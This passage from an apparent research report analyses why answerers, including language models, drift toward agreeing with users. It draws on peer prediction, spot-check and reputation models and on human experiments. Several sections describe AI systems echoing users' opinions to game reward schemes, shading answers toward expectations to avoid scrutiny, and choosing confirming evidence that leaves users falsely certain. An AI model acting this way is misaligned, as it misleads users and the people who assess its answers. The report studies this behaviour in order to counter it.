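Answerers can also agree by all relying on something that is easy to see but irrelevant to the question. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who grade each other's essays. Judging an essay's quality takes effort, but anyone can see at a glance how long it is. If all the students grade by length, their grades will match, and a system that uses only the grades can't detect that they reflect length instead of quality.

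Some peer-prediction rules try to make honest reporting the best-paid equilibrium. Gao and colleagues show that this works only if graders have no other shared information to coordinate on. They prove that, under any rule that doesn't require the designer to know how the graders' information is distributed, there are situations in which all the graders would be better off coordinating on a signal that takes little effort to obtain than reading carefully.

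A user's opinion could serve as that low-effort signal for language models. One of the rules Gao and colleagues examine gives 1 point when two people give the same answer to an item and subtracts the rate at which their answers to unrelated items would match. Suppose two answerers are each right 80% of the time, independently, and "yes" is correct for half the questions. Their honest answers match on 68% of questions and would match by chance on 50%, so they average 0.18 points per question. If both repeat the opinion of a user who says "yes" half the time, they always match and average 0.50.

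The Bayesian Truth Serum does not reward this scheme. If every reply in a group gives the user's view and predicts that all the others will too, the view is exactly as common as predicted and every reply scores zero. But equal scores give training no basis for changing the model, so a model that already replies this way will continue to do so. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* also points out that a group in which every reply states the opposite of what the model believes would score as well as an honest group. The method therefore depends on the model starting out mostly honest.

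Gao and colleagues compare peer prediction with a simpler scheme for the essays, in which a teacher or assistant grades a random few. Students earn points for matching those grades and a fixed number of points for the rest. The researchers prove that, for all the peer-prediction rules of this kind they know of, adding peer prediction doesn't reduce the number of essays the teacher has to grade, and can increase it. With fixed points, the checks only have to make it worthwhile for one student to read carefully, whatever the others do. With peer prediction, the checks also have to outweigh the reward for going along with a group that doesn't read carefully.

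This is a strong argument for spot checks wherever they are possible. The argument depends on the teacher's grades being unbiased, even if they are imperfect. For a question about the causes of a war, there may be nobody whose grades can be trusted to be unbiased.

### Agreement among models

Even when models answer independently and honestly, their agreement may be only weak evidence that they are right. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models yes/no and true/false questions and collected 25 answers from each model to each question. They combined the answers in several ways, including majority votes and votes weighted by confidence, but no method consistently beat a single answer. On 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training, all the methods did about as well as tossing a coin.

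The researchers also tried choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than respondents predicted, a method that Prelec developed with Seung and McCoy. Most people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg and that most people will get it wrong, so that respondents on average predict that only 8% will answer "no". "No" is then surprisingly popular, and the method picks it over the majority's answer.

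The surprisingly popular method requires a minority that knows the truth and expects to be outvoted, which language models may not provide. On 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test for advanced AI models, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The exam's designers had rejected questions that leading models could already answer, so these 35 are unusually hard. Reversing the method did no better than chance on the other tests, so a developer couldn't rely on it.

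When more than one model got a mathematics problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Some of this similarity does not come from shared knowledge. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs agreed more often than chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. The models were also better at predicting what other models would say than at judging whether an answer was correct.

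Discussion among models doesn't necessarily help. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that when small models, with up to nine billion parameters, discussed factual claims in groups, some groups came to agree confidently on false ones. It also reports that changing which models could talk to each other made little difference.

Agreement is more useful when models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used consensus across different models to choose among twelve solutions that one strong model had written for each problem. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, this did as well as a selector that knew the correct answers. The paper attributes this to the models' errors being less correlated, but finds that shared errors still limit what consensus can achieve. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues accept that models with truly different training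 might do better. They suggest using predicted agreement among current models as a warning that a question needs outside evidence.

### Honest answers and correct answers

These results about voting don't refute the case for peer prediction, which is meant to make an answerer report what it believes. In the running example, an answerer who always says "yes" to please the judge is right 70% of the time, and one who reports its evidence is right 80% of the time. Rewarding honesty would therefore produce ten more correct answers in every hundred without anyone checking them, though the judge would still not know which twenty were wrong.

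Like training for consistency, a reward for honesty preserves any false belief the model already has, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* acknowledges. Accuracy could improve in that experiment because the model had usually learned the right answer but abandoned it under pressure.

A judge can remove the incentive to agree without verifying answers, though the reward must still encourage informative answers. If answerers have related priors and don't collude, the judge can reward honesty by comparing their answers with one another. But a false belief that all the answerers share will earn the same reward as a true one, and the judge needs evidence from outside the group to tell the two apart.

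## Whether checking answers removes the incentive

Checking gives the judge evidence from outside the group, and it gives the answerer something to lose by agreeing when its own evidence points the other way. But checking takes time and money, so most judges can check only some of the answers they score. In one economic model, checking a modest share of answers is enough to make honesty the answerer's best strategy, but in another, even checking every answer is not.

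### How much checking makes a source honest

In the running example of Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, normal news sources misreport 21% of their contrary evidence when nobody checks them. The full model adds a chance μ that readers later learn the truth, whatever the source reported. High-quality sources are never wrong, so readers lose all trust in a source they catch in a mistake.

Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that misreporting falls as μ rises, and stops completely once μ reaches a threshold below 1. A source with evidence for "no" compares

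gain from saying "yes" = (1 − μ) × gain if readers learn nothing more + μ × gain if they learn the truth.

The first gain is positive, because readers like agreement. The second is negative, because the source's evidence suggests that "yes" is wrong.

The threshold for the running example shows how much checking this might take. The calculation is this report's own, not Gentzkow and Shapiro's. It keeps the earlier assumptions, including that half of all sources are high quality, and treats readers' trust in a source as that source's payoff. If normal sources are honest and nobody checks, a source that says "yes" gets trust of 0.53 instead of 0.44, a gain of 0.09. Trust rises to 0.56 if a check confirms the answer and falls to zero if a check refutes it.

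The trust a source expects after a check depends on its own prior. If it started out undecided, evidence for "no" leaves it 80% sure of "no", so it expects trust of 0.44 after a checked "no" and 0.11 after a checked "yes". Saying "yes" therefore lowers its expected trust by 0.33 when readers check. This loss balances the gain of 0.09 from an unchecked "yes" when readers check about 21% of answers. (This figure matches the share of contrary evidence that unchecked sources misreport only by coincidence.) Checking only 10% of answers would cut misreporting from 21% of contrary evidence to 12%.

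If the source shares the readers' 70% prior, the same evidence leaves it only 63% sure of "no". It now loses 0.15 by saying "yes" when readers check. Readers have to check about 38% of answers to make the source honest. The table shows the results for other priors.

| Readers' prior for "yes" | Checks needed if the source starts undecided | Checks needed if the source shares the readers' prior |
|---|---|---|
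| 0.60 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.70 | 21% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 26% | 60% |
| 0.79 | 31% | 90% |

The last column rises steeply because a source that shares a strong prior is barely persuaded by its own contrary evidence. If the prior were above 0.8, the source would think "yes" more likely whatever its evidence showed, and agreeing would be its honest best guess. Checking a few answers therefore works best when the source has reason to be confident in its disagreement.

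Rival sources can do the checking. In an extension of the model, one newspaper has a scoop and its competitors then learn the truth. Independent competitors report it honestly to protect their own reputations, so the first paper becomes more honest as the number of competitors grows. But if one company owns all the papers and readers judge them as a group, the others always confirm the first report to protect their shared reputation, and adding more papers changes nothing.

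Gentzkow and Shapiro also looked for evidence that feedback keeps sources honest. When weather forecasters predict a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time, and everyone soon learns whether they were right. Between 1994 and 2000, the *New York Times* sports editors did not generally favour New York's two football teams once the betting odds were taken into account. They picked the Giants more often than the average team and the Jets less often. These findings fit the model, but neither comparison varies only the amount of feedback. People also act on weather forecasts at once, which gives forecasters another reason to be accurate.

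### When the answer is an estimate

Cheng and Reshidi studied answers on a continuous scale, such as the number of days a building job will take. A company advertises how precise its AI model is, based on the tasks the model does best. The model may be less precise on the topic a particular user asks about, and the user doesn't know whether it is. A model as precise as advertised would report its honest best estimate, and users judge each answer by how likely it is to have come from such a model. The company decides in advance how a less precise model should turn its estimates into answers. It wants users to be as confident as possible that the model is as precise as advertised, and gains nothing from agreement itself.

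Suppose, as before, that a user expects the job to take 100 days, with a standard deviation of 10. An honest best estimate moves from 100 part of the way towards the model's evidence, and moves further when the evidence is more precise. In Cheng and Reshidi's worked case, converted here into days, a model as precise as advertised would move 97% of the way, but the actual model should move only 30%. If the evidence points to 120 days, the advertised model would answer 119.4 and the actual model should answer 106. Over many questions, the standard deviation of honest answers around the user's expectation would be 9.8 days for the advertised model and 5.5 days for the actual one.

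An answer far from what the user expected therefore suggests that the model is precise. Suppose a user expects an answer of about 100 days, is 50% confident that the model is as good as advertised, and assumes its answers are honest. An answer of exactly 100 days lowers that confidence to 36%, while 110 raises it to 64% and 120 to 98%. This gives the company a reason to exaggerate by moving its answers further from the user's expectation than the evidence justifies.

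Cheng and Reshidi prove that if users check every answer with the same probability, the best policy is to multiply the distance from the user's expectation by a fixed number greater than 1. In the worked case, their formula gives these answers when the model's honest estimate is 110 days.

| Share of answers users check | Answer that is best for the company |
|---|---|
| None | 118.0 |
| A quarter | 111.9 |
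| All | 110.6 |

Checking restrains the company because a model as precise as advertised would usually be within a couple of days of the truth, so users who check will notice a large exaggeration. But checking never brings the answer all the way back to 110. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain at first grows in proportion to it, so a very small exaggeration still benefits the company.

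An error of 0.6 days hardly matters, but the remaining exaggeration is larger when the company makes a more modest claim about its model, because users who check then expect larger errors. If the advertised model moved 60% of the way towards its evidence instead of 97%, the company would answer 112.4 even if users checked everything.

### How checking surprises produces sycophancy

People often accept an answer they expected without checking it and look more closely at one that surprises them. Cheng and Reshidi's worked case includes such users, who never check an answer of exactly 100 days but check about 15% of answers of 103 days, 23% of answers of 105 days, and close to 25% of answers further from 100.

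The company now does best by moving answers towards 100 when the model's honest estimate is within about 8 days of 100, as about 85% of estimates are. When the estimate is further away, the company still exaggerates, because the chance of a check has stopped rising and bold answers again look precise.

The company shades its answers in this way to avoid checks. Even an honest answer from the less precise model has a typical error of 8.4 days, compared with 1.7 days for a model as precise as advertised, so almost any check will damage the company's reputation. The easiest way to avoid checks is to give the answers users expect. The model becomes sycophantic even though nobody enjoys agreement or rewards it directly.

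This result depends on surprising answers being checked sufficiently more often than expected ones. Sycophancy then spreads to more answers as the company advertises greater precision, because each check becomes more damaging. It disappears when the model is nearly as precise as advertised. It also disappears when the model has almost no information, because its honest answers would then all be close to 100 and would reveal its imprecision unless the company exaggerated them. Cheng and Reshidi therefore expect sycophancy to vary between topics, but not always to increase as the model falls further short of its advertised precision.

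Checking surprising answers doesn't always make sense for a user who only wants an accurate estimate. A surprising answer is more likely to have come from the more precise model, so if answers are honest, it needs checking less. Checking it more often makes sense if the stakes rise quickly with surprise. For instance, an employee might be blamed for a mistake only if they departed from the usual plan.

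Cheng and Reshidi also prove that no rule for choosing which answers to check makes honest reporting the company's best policy. This result concerns the exact optimum and doesn't establish how large the distortion will be, and 110.6 is very close to 110. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how companies set such policies. It shows that removing rewards for agreement from training may not be enough if the company still profits from avoiding scrutiny.

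### Why the two models disagree

In both models, the weaker source tries to match the stronger one's pattern of answers. On a yes/no question, the stronger source agrees with the readers more often, so they take agreement as a sign of quality. When answers are estimates, the stronger source's answers are more spread out, so a bold estimate makes a source look better to readers.

The models also differ in how small a lie can be. A source that gives estimates can shift its answer by half a day at very little risk. A source that must say "yes" or "no" can't lie by a small amount, so every lie risks the full penalty for being wrong, and enough checking makes that risk larger than the gain from lying.

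Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, found the same contrast in a model where the judge always learns the outcome. The expert wants to look well informed but doesn't know how good their information is. On a yes/no question, the expert can be honest as long as the judge's prior is weaker than the expert's average accuracy. An expert who is right 75% of the time can honestly contradict a judge who is 60% sure, but not one who is 80% sure. With finely graded information, complete honesty fails for almost every combination of prior and payoff.

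Reputation can push estimates in either direction. Ottaviani and Sørensen's companion paper, *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), considers forecasters who don't know their own ability. If such a forecaster, like the earlier answerer, shares the judge's expectation of 100 days and measures 140, the honest report is 120. A market that expects honesty will infer the measurement of 140 from that report and later compare it with the outcome. But the forecaster expects the outcome to be near 120, so reports 110 to make the market believe the measurement was 120.

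Forecasters who know their own ability can have the opposite incentive. More able forecasters have more varied estimates, so if the market expects an honest best estimate, a forecaster can look more able by exaggerating. The company in Cheng and Reshidi's model knows how precise its model is, which helps explain why it exaggerates when users check every answer equally often.

If the market understands these incentives, its estimates will still be right on average, but it will learn less from the forecasts. In one equilibrium of the forecasting model, the forecaster reveals only whether the measurement was above or below 100 days. The market's best estimate is then 105.6 days for any measurement above 100, whether it was 101 or 140, and 94.4 days for any measurement below 100. This loss of detail hurts anyone who has to plan the job.

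### A laboratory test with outcomes that are always revealed

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the yes/no version on 94 people. A reporter drew a ball with a coloured shell and a hidden core from one of two urns, without knowing which. In the informative urn, the shell always matched the core. In the other, the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. The reporter then sent an evaluator a message about the shell, and could report an orange shell as blue but not a blue shell as orange. After seeing the message and then the core, the evaluator estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. Higher estimates earned the reporter more money.

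On average the shell matched the core 75% of the time, so in theory honesty can be an equilibrium when 60% of cores are blue, but not when 80% are. Once reporters had some experience, they chose to be honest 49% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. The stronger prior made them less honest, as predicted, but they misreported about half the time even under the weaker one. About 30% of reporters were mostly honest under both priors, which may reflect a dislike of lying.

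Reporters did learn to be honest when 60% of cores were blue and the evaluator was a computer that always believed them. So how evaluators responded mattered as well as the check. In all the games with human evaluators, the evaluator saw the core every time, so reporters who misreported were not counting on escaping a check.

### Paying for accuracy instead of reputation

In all these models, a check affects the answerer only by changing what the judge thinks of the answerer's quality. The judge could instead promise to pay according to the error the check finds. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that a forecaster then does best by reporting an honest best estimate.

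If the answerer pays a penalty equal to the squared error, then

expected penalty = (report − best estimate)² + remaining uncertainty.

If an answerer's best estimate is 110 days, reporting 118 adds 64 to the expected penalty, and reporting 100 adds 100. The penalty doesn't depend on the judge's expectation or on the pattern of answers that a better source would give. Checking only a random sample of answers scales down the expected penalty, but the best report is still 110.

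On a yes/no question, the judge can pay 1 for an answer that a check confirms and nothing for one it refutes. A source that is 63% sure of "no" should then say "no", even if the judge checks only one answer in fifty. The thresholds of 21% and 38% no longer apply. If the judge checks very rarely, the expected reward for honesty is small and other motives could outweigh it, so the judge should pay more for each confirmed answer.

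For this to work, unchecked answers must receive a fixed reward. If the judge scores them by plausibility, "yes" still gets 0.90 and "no" gets 0.63. A source that shares the judge's prior will then be honest only if the judge checks at least 51% of answers; for a source that started undecided, the threshold is 31%. A developer who combines occasional checks with a reward model faces this problem, because the reward model still rewards agreement on the unchecked answers.

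The judge also has to base rewards on the size of each error, rather than on who came closest. *The strategy of professional forecasting* analyses contests in which the most accurate of many forecasters wins a prize. Most contestants cluster near what everyone expected, so a forecaster who is right about something unusual shares the prize with fewer people. This gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate how far their estimates are from the expected value. In the earlier example, where the measurement is 140 and the honest estimate is 120, the equilibrium forecast is 124.7. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of real forecasts whose errors fit this kind of exaggeration. A leaderboard that checks every answer against the truth can therefore still reward something other than the best estimate.

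Rewarding accuracy is a convincing reply to Cheng and Reshidi when the judge controls the reward, as do employers and developers who train models with verifiable rewards. It is less convincing for the users in Cheng and Reshidi's model, who can't pay the company according to the size of its errors and can only decide whether to keep using its product. Even if the company trains its AI on checked answers, it will still profit from looking reliable. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that forecasters who care about both accuracy and reputation may lean towards what the market expects.

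### Choosing which answers to check

Judges can undo the benefit of rewarding accuracy if they check mainly the answers that surprise them. Suppose a judge expects 100 days, checks 5% of reports within 5 days of that figure and 50% of all others, and penalizes each checked report by its squared error. An answerer's best estimate is 110 days, with a variance of 70. Reporting 110 carries an expected penalty of 35, because the judge checks that report half the time. Reporting 105 has a larger expected squared error but an expected penalty of only 4.75, because the judge rarely checks it.

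The company in Cheng and Reshidi's model faces almost the same choice when it advertises near-perfect precision. As the advertised precision approaches perfection, the company's best policy is to minimise the chance of a check multiplied by the expected squared error. Their result about sycophancy is therefore also a reason to be wary of penalties for inaccuracy when the chance of a penalty depends on the answer.

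The judge can correct for this by dividing each penalty by the chance that the answer would be checked. The penalty for a mistake the judge had a 5% chance of finding is then ten times the penalty for the same mistake found with a 50% chance. The expected penalties become 70 for the honest report and 95 for the report of 105, so honesty is the better choice again. This works only if every answer has some chance of being checked, including those that seem obviously right.

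The choice of which answers to check matters even more when the judge can't set payments and has to rely on reputation. The next table applies Gentzkow and Shapiro's model to the running example, with readers who choose what to check after seeing the source's report. It shows the share of contrary evidence that normal sources misreport in equilibrium. These figures are also this report's own calculations.

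| What readers check | Source starts undecided | Source shares the readers' prior |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 21% |
| A quarter of all answers, at random | 0% | 9% |
| Every "no" and no "yes" | 24% | 53% |
| 30% of "yes" answers and no "no" | 0% | 0% |

Checking every surprising answer, meaning every "no", is worse than checking nothing. It gives a normal source a reason to say "yes", because a check would destroy its reputation if its honest "no" turned out to be wrong, while nobody would discover a wrong "yes". Checking 30% of the "yes" answers instead makes both kinds of source honest. It also takes less effort, since readers check only about 20% of all answers, compared with between 24% and 30% when they check every "no".

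A rater who looks up only the claims that sound wrong is like the readers who check every "no". Someone who believes that milk causes osteoporosis will look up a reply that denies it but accept one that repeats it. If the rater checks accurately, they will find that the denial is correct. But a model that is unsure of the facts still does better to repeat the claim, because the rater will give that answer a high score without checking it.

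For yes/no questions, judges who can check only a few answers should therefore spend much of that effort on the ones they already believe. For estimates, checking mostly the expected answers could encourage exaggeration, because bold answers would mostly go unchecked. Picking estimates to check at random, without looking at them first, avoids favouring either kind of answer.

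## Whether agreement is good evidence in practice

Judges who can't check an answer may still learn something from whether it matches their own. In theory, a match is evidence that the answer is right if the judge does better than chance and makes mistakes independently of the answerer. Psychologists and economists have studied whether people can use agreement this way and what happens when those conditions fail.

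### Learning whom to trust without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung asked 46 people which of two boxes contained more dots. The boxes appeared for 160 milliseconds, and the researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 70% of the time. After answering and rating their confidence, participants heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers and could revise their answer. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

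Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60% of the time. In each pair, one adviser was always right when claiming to be sure, while the other's stated confidence was unrelated to accuracy. All four made their mistakes independently of the participants.

The researchers measured an adviser's influence by how far participants shifted their confidence after hearing the advice. The accurate advisers had more influence in both groups, including the one that received no feedback. The result held for agreeing and disagreeing advice separately, so participants weren't just reacting more strongly to advice they liked.

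Participants also rated each adviser on qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness. Across the two groups, they rated the accurate advisers as more competent, though the difference was not statistically significant in the no-feedback group alone (p = 0.07). The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups, but with only 23 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of feedback.

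Even so, the people without feedback did well. Each heard only 200 answers from each pair of advisers, too few to tell the pairs apart reliably just by counting agreements. Pescetelli and Yeung think participants learned faster by also considering how sure they were of their own answers.

### Advisers who share the judge's mistakes

In a second experiment with another 46 people, the researchers set how often each adviser agreed with a participant when the participant was right and when the participant was wrong. This let them create advisers who agreed often but were inaccurate, like someone who shares the participant's biases.

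The researchers' settings imply how much participants should have learned from each adviser. Before hearing any advice, a participant had a 70% chance of being right.

| Adviser's accuracy | How often the adviser agrees | Chance the participant is right if the adviser agrees | Chance the participant is right if the adviser disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 81% | 25% |
| 80% | 60% | 92% | 38% |
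| 60% | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 63% |

Agreement from the inaccurate adviser who usually agreed was worthless as evidence, because participants' chance of being right was 69%, about the same as before they heard it. Agreement from the accurate adviser who often disagreed was the most informative, because that adviser rarely repeated a participant's mistakes.

Participants without feedback rated advisers who usually agreed with them as more competent, and the advisers' accuracy made no detectable difference to these ratings. Accuracy had a small effect on how much the advisers influenced them (p = 0.05), but agreement had a larger effect. Participants with feedback rated accurate advisers much more highly, but they also gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, even when two advisers were equally accurate. Participants may therefore have valued agreement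 for more than what it indicated about accuracy.

The third experiment tested whether participants' confidence affected what they learned from agreement. Three advisers were each right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant on 58% of questions, but they differed in when they agreed. When the participant was right and felt sure, the "bias-sharing" adviser agreed 80% of the time and the "anti-bias" adviser 60%. When the participant was right but unsure, these figures were reversed. The third adviser agreed 70% of the time in both cases.

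The 23 people without feedback rated the bias-sharing adviser highest, while the 25 with feedback rated that adviser lowest and the anti-bias adviser highest. The anti-bias adviser was more useful, because confirmation helps most when someone is unsure. Without feedback, the bias-sharing adviser's lead over the anti-bias adviser was not significant, so the clearest evidence is the difference between the two groups' ratings.

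Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated larger groups. They created two equally accurate populations, one inclined to answer "A" and the other "B", and had their members exchange opinions and learn whom to trust. Without feedback, members came to trust people who shared their inclination. The two populations kept their biases if members also chose their advisers by trust, but the biases soon faded if members consulted people at random or often learned the right answer.

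### How a small bias becomes a large difference in trust

Gentzkow and colleagues give a formula for this distortion in their model of people who judge news sources without realising that their own reasoning is biased. Accuracy is a correlation with the truth, and bias is a correlation with a political position that has no connection with the truth. If people know how accurate their own reasoning is, then in the long run,

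trust in a source = source's accuracy + (person's bias × source's bias) / person's accuracy.

Suppose a conservative's reasoning has an accuracy of 0.1 and a bias of 0.05 to the right, and a liberal's has the same accuracy and an equal bias to the left. A right-leaning source has an accuracy of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5. The conservative comes to estimate its accuracy at 0.75, and the liberal at 0.25. Both correctly estimate a neutral source's accuracy at 0.70, so the conservative trusts the slanted source more than the better neutral one. If their own reasoning had an accuracy of 0.8, the conservative would estimate the right-leaning source's accuracy at 0.53 and the liberal at 0.47, so both would prefer the neutral source.

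People in the model can also become overconfident if they are unsure how accurate their own reasoning is and know where their party stands on each issue. A biased person finds that their conclusions match their party's position and certain news reports more closely than weak but unbiased reasoning would. Since they rule out bias, they conclude that their reasoning must be better than they thought. Suppose their reasoning has an accuracy of 0.05 and a bias of 0.10, and one source's reports contain only truth and slant, with no random error. The person will then conclude that their accuracy is at least 0.11, more than double the real figure. Gentzkow and colleagues prove that nobody in the model becomes underconfident.

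Reading sources from both sides doesn't necessarily help, because people judge every source with the same biased reasoning. In some versions of the model, it leaves disagreement unchanged or makes it worse. All these results depend on people having little or no doubt about their own impartiality. Gentzkow and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people underestimate their own biases, but they don't test the model on data.

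### Inference or wishful thinking

People may also favour agreement because they like to hear that they are right. Lord, Ross and Lepper's 1979 experiment is often taken as evidence of this. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it, then showed each student two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. The researchers swapped the two studies' methods between students, so that neither conclusion always came with the same method.

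Students used a scale from −8 to 8 to rate how well each study had been done. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 50 supporters and 68 opponents and found the same pattern.

| Raters | Study finding that the death penalty deters | Study finding that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, replication | 4.0 | 0.8 |
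| Opponents, replication | −0.6 | 2.3 |

In 1979, students on both sides also reported that reading the two studies had made their views more extreme. This second finding is much less secure, because every student read both studies and the researchers relied on the students' own reports of how their views had changed. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read different evidence, supporters and opponents both moved towards what the evidence showed.

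People who mark down unwelcome evidence may therefore still learn from it. The judge in the running example gives an honest "no" only 0.63 but still comes to think "no" more likely than "yes". Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even people who evaluate evidence without bias can become more extreme after reading a mixed set of studies.

Lord, Ross and Lepper saw the students' main error as using the evidence to strengthen the belief that had justified the uneven ratings in the first place, rather than as the uneven ratings themselves (quoted in MacCoun, 1998, *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*). A student who discounts a study because it contradicts a belief can't then count the study's weakness as a further reason for the belief.

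Experts also favour answers they agree with. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described the same procedures but reported different results. The reviewers judged the manuscripts more favourably when the results supported their own views. MacCoun adds that reviewers who disliked the results were more likely to notice an accidental error in the manuscript. They checked unwelcome answers more carefully, as does a rater who looks up only the claims that sound wrong.

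Belief and preference are hard to separate in these experiments, because supporters of the death penalty both think that it deters murder and want to be right about that. Koehler partly avoided the problem in 1993 by using two fictitious issues. According to MacCoun, Koehler first gave people weak or strong beliefs about these issues, then showed them studies of high or low quality. People rated studies that fitted their new beliefs more favourably, and the effect was larger when the beliefs were strong. The participants had little reason to care which side of an invented dispute was right, so inference explains the result better than wishful thinking does, although people may become attached even to a belief they have just acquired.

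Koehler then sent a description of a telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied, according to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013). Both groups gave better ratings to studies whose results they agreed with. The tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, though only marginally significant. A strong tendency would be reasonable in someone with good grounds for thinking telepathy almost impossible, because a positive result would be much more likely to come from a faulty experiment than from telepathy. But we would also expect it from someone who simply disliked the idea.

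### Removing inference from the experiment

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) designed an experiment in which agreement gave people no information about a source's reliability. He asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions, such as what the murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. For each question, they gave a number that they thought the answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying that the answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that the message was true.

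Suppose someone guesses 60 murders per million people. By their own account, the answer is equally likely to be above or below 60, so True News and Fake News are equally likely to say "higher". Someone following Bayes' rule would therefore find "higher" and "lower" equally believable. A Republican might prefer to hear that the rate was higher under Obama, and a Democrat that it was lower, but neither message fits their stated beliefs better than the other.

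Participants nevertheless thought that messages favouring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages favouring the other party. The gap was significant for eight of the nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Participants trusted messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, less than messages favouring their own party but more than messages favouring the other. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and confirmed the main results.

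This preference also made existing mistakes harder to correct. Someone whose guess was too high would hear "lower" from True News and "higher" from Fake News. On political topics, participants rated the false messages 6 percentage points more likely to be true than the true ones. They did not do this on neutral topics.

Thaler's design can separate a preference for welcome news from Bayesian inference. It also rules out some common mistakes in inference, such as relying too much on a prior or reacting too little to evidence, because those mistakes would affect both messages equally. Participants who gave a second guess were also more likely to move it in the direction of a message favouring their party, as they would if they believed the message and were not supporting it just to make a political point.

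A remaining possibility is that participants guessed hastily and thought of more reasons for their party's side once they saw the message. Thaler found no sign that they spent longer on one kind of message than the other, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The experiment can't show how much of people's ordinary preference for agreement comes from inference, because it leaves participants nothing to infer. The 9-point gap is evidence that wishful thinking exists, but it doesn't show that wishful thinking explains the ratings in Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment. *Of preferences and priors* comes closer to separating inference from wishful thinking. It compared partisans' ratings of a study with ratings given before people knew whether the study's results suited their politics. What partisans wanted to be true and what they already believed independently affected their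 ratings.

Koehler's participants had no stake in the invented disputes, but they still favoured studies that matched what they believed. Choosing people with no stake in a question to score answers would therefore remove only part of the reward for agreement.

### Evidence chosen to match the user's opinion

A chatbot can mislead users even when they reason correctly from what they see and have no desire to be proved right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a user who states a hypothesis and then receives examples that the chatbot has chosen as if the hypothesis were true. The user mistakes these examples for an unbiased sample of the world.

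Suppose 100 users each think that "yes" is 70% likely. Seventy of them suggest "yes" to the chatbot and thirty suggest "no". Each then receives ten pieces of evidence, which they assume are independent and each 80% reliable. Because the chatbot fits the evidence to the user's suggestion, about eight pieces support it and two oppose it. Whatever the truth is, seventy users end up more than 99.9% sure of "yes" and the other thirty more than 99.9% sure of "no". With unbiased evidence, nearly all 100 would have become confident of the correct answer.

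The average belief in "yes" among the 100 users is still 70%. Batista and Griffiths prove this in general:

average belief after the chatbot's evidence = belief before it.

The proof assumes that users suggest each hypothesis in proportion to how likely they think it is. If all 100 suggested the more likely answer instead, they would become nearly certain of "yes", and the average would rise. But it would rise just as much if the answer were "no", so the users would be no better informed.

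The researchers tested the idea on 557 people with a version of Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. They guessed a rule, estimated the chance that it was right, then saw a new sequence from an AI model, GPT-5.1, and repeated this until they had made three guesses. The true rule was that all three numbers were even, but someone who sees 2-4-6 may well guess "even numbers that go up by two". Seeing 8-10-12 would seem to confirm this narrower rule, but 2-8-14 would disprove it.

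| How the AI model chose new sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the person guessed | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the model without special instructions did about as badly as those whose model was told to confirm their guesses, and they too became more confident. Five times as many people found the rule when they saw random sequences. In a fifth group, the model praised people's thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. Praise therefore seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples.

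Some comparisons support the theory less well than others. People shown confirming sequences and people shown contradicting ones did not differ significantly in how often they discovered the rule. About 16% of the random group failed to give a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. Even if that many people had dropped out of the random group and all of them had failed to find the rule, about 25% would still have found it, so dropouts probably don't explain the random group's success. The puzzle also had low stakes, and people may respond differently when they discuss politics or their own lives.

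Every confirming sequence followed the true rule, so checking each one against it would have revealed no errors. The selection of true examples misled users. So a judge who verifies every statement in an answer may still need to ask how the answerer chose its evidence.

### When agreement stops being evidence

Agreement gives a judge almost no evidence if the judge is close to guessing. Pescetelli and Yeung's simulations show this in two populations that differed in accuracy but had no biases. Accurate members learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, but the least accurate members barely could. Giving less weight to distrusted advisers made the accurate members more accurate but didn't improve the inaccurate ones.

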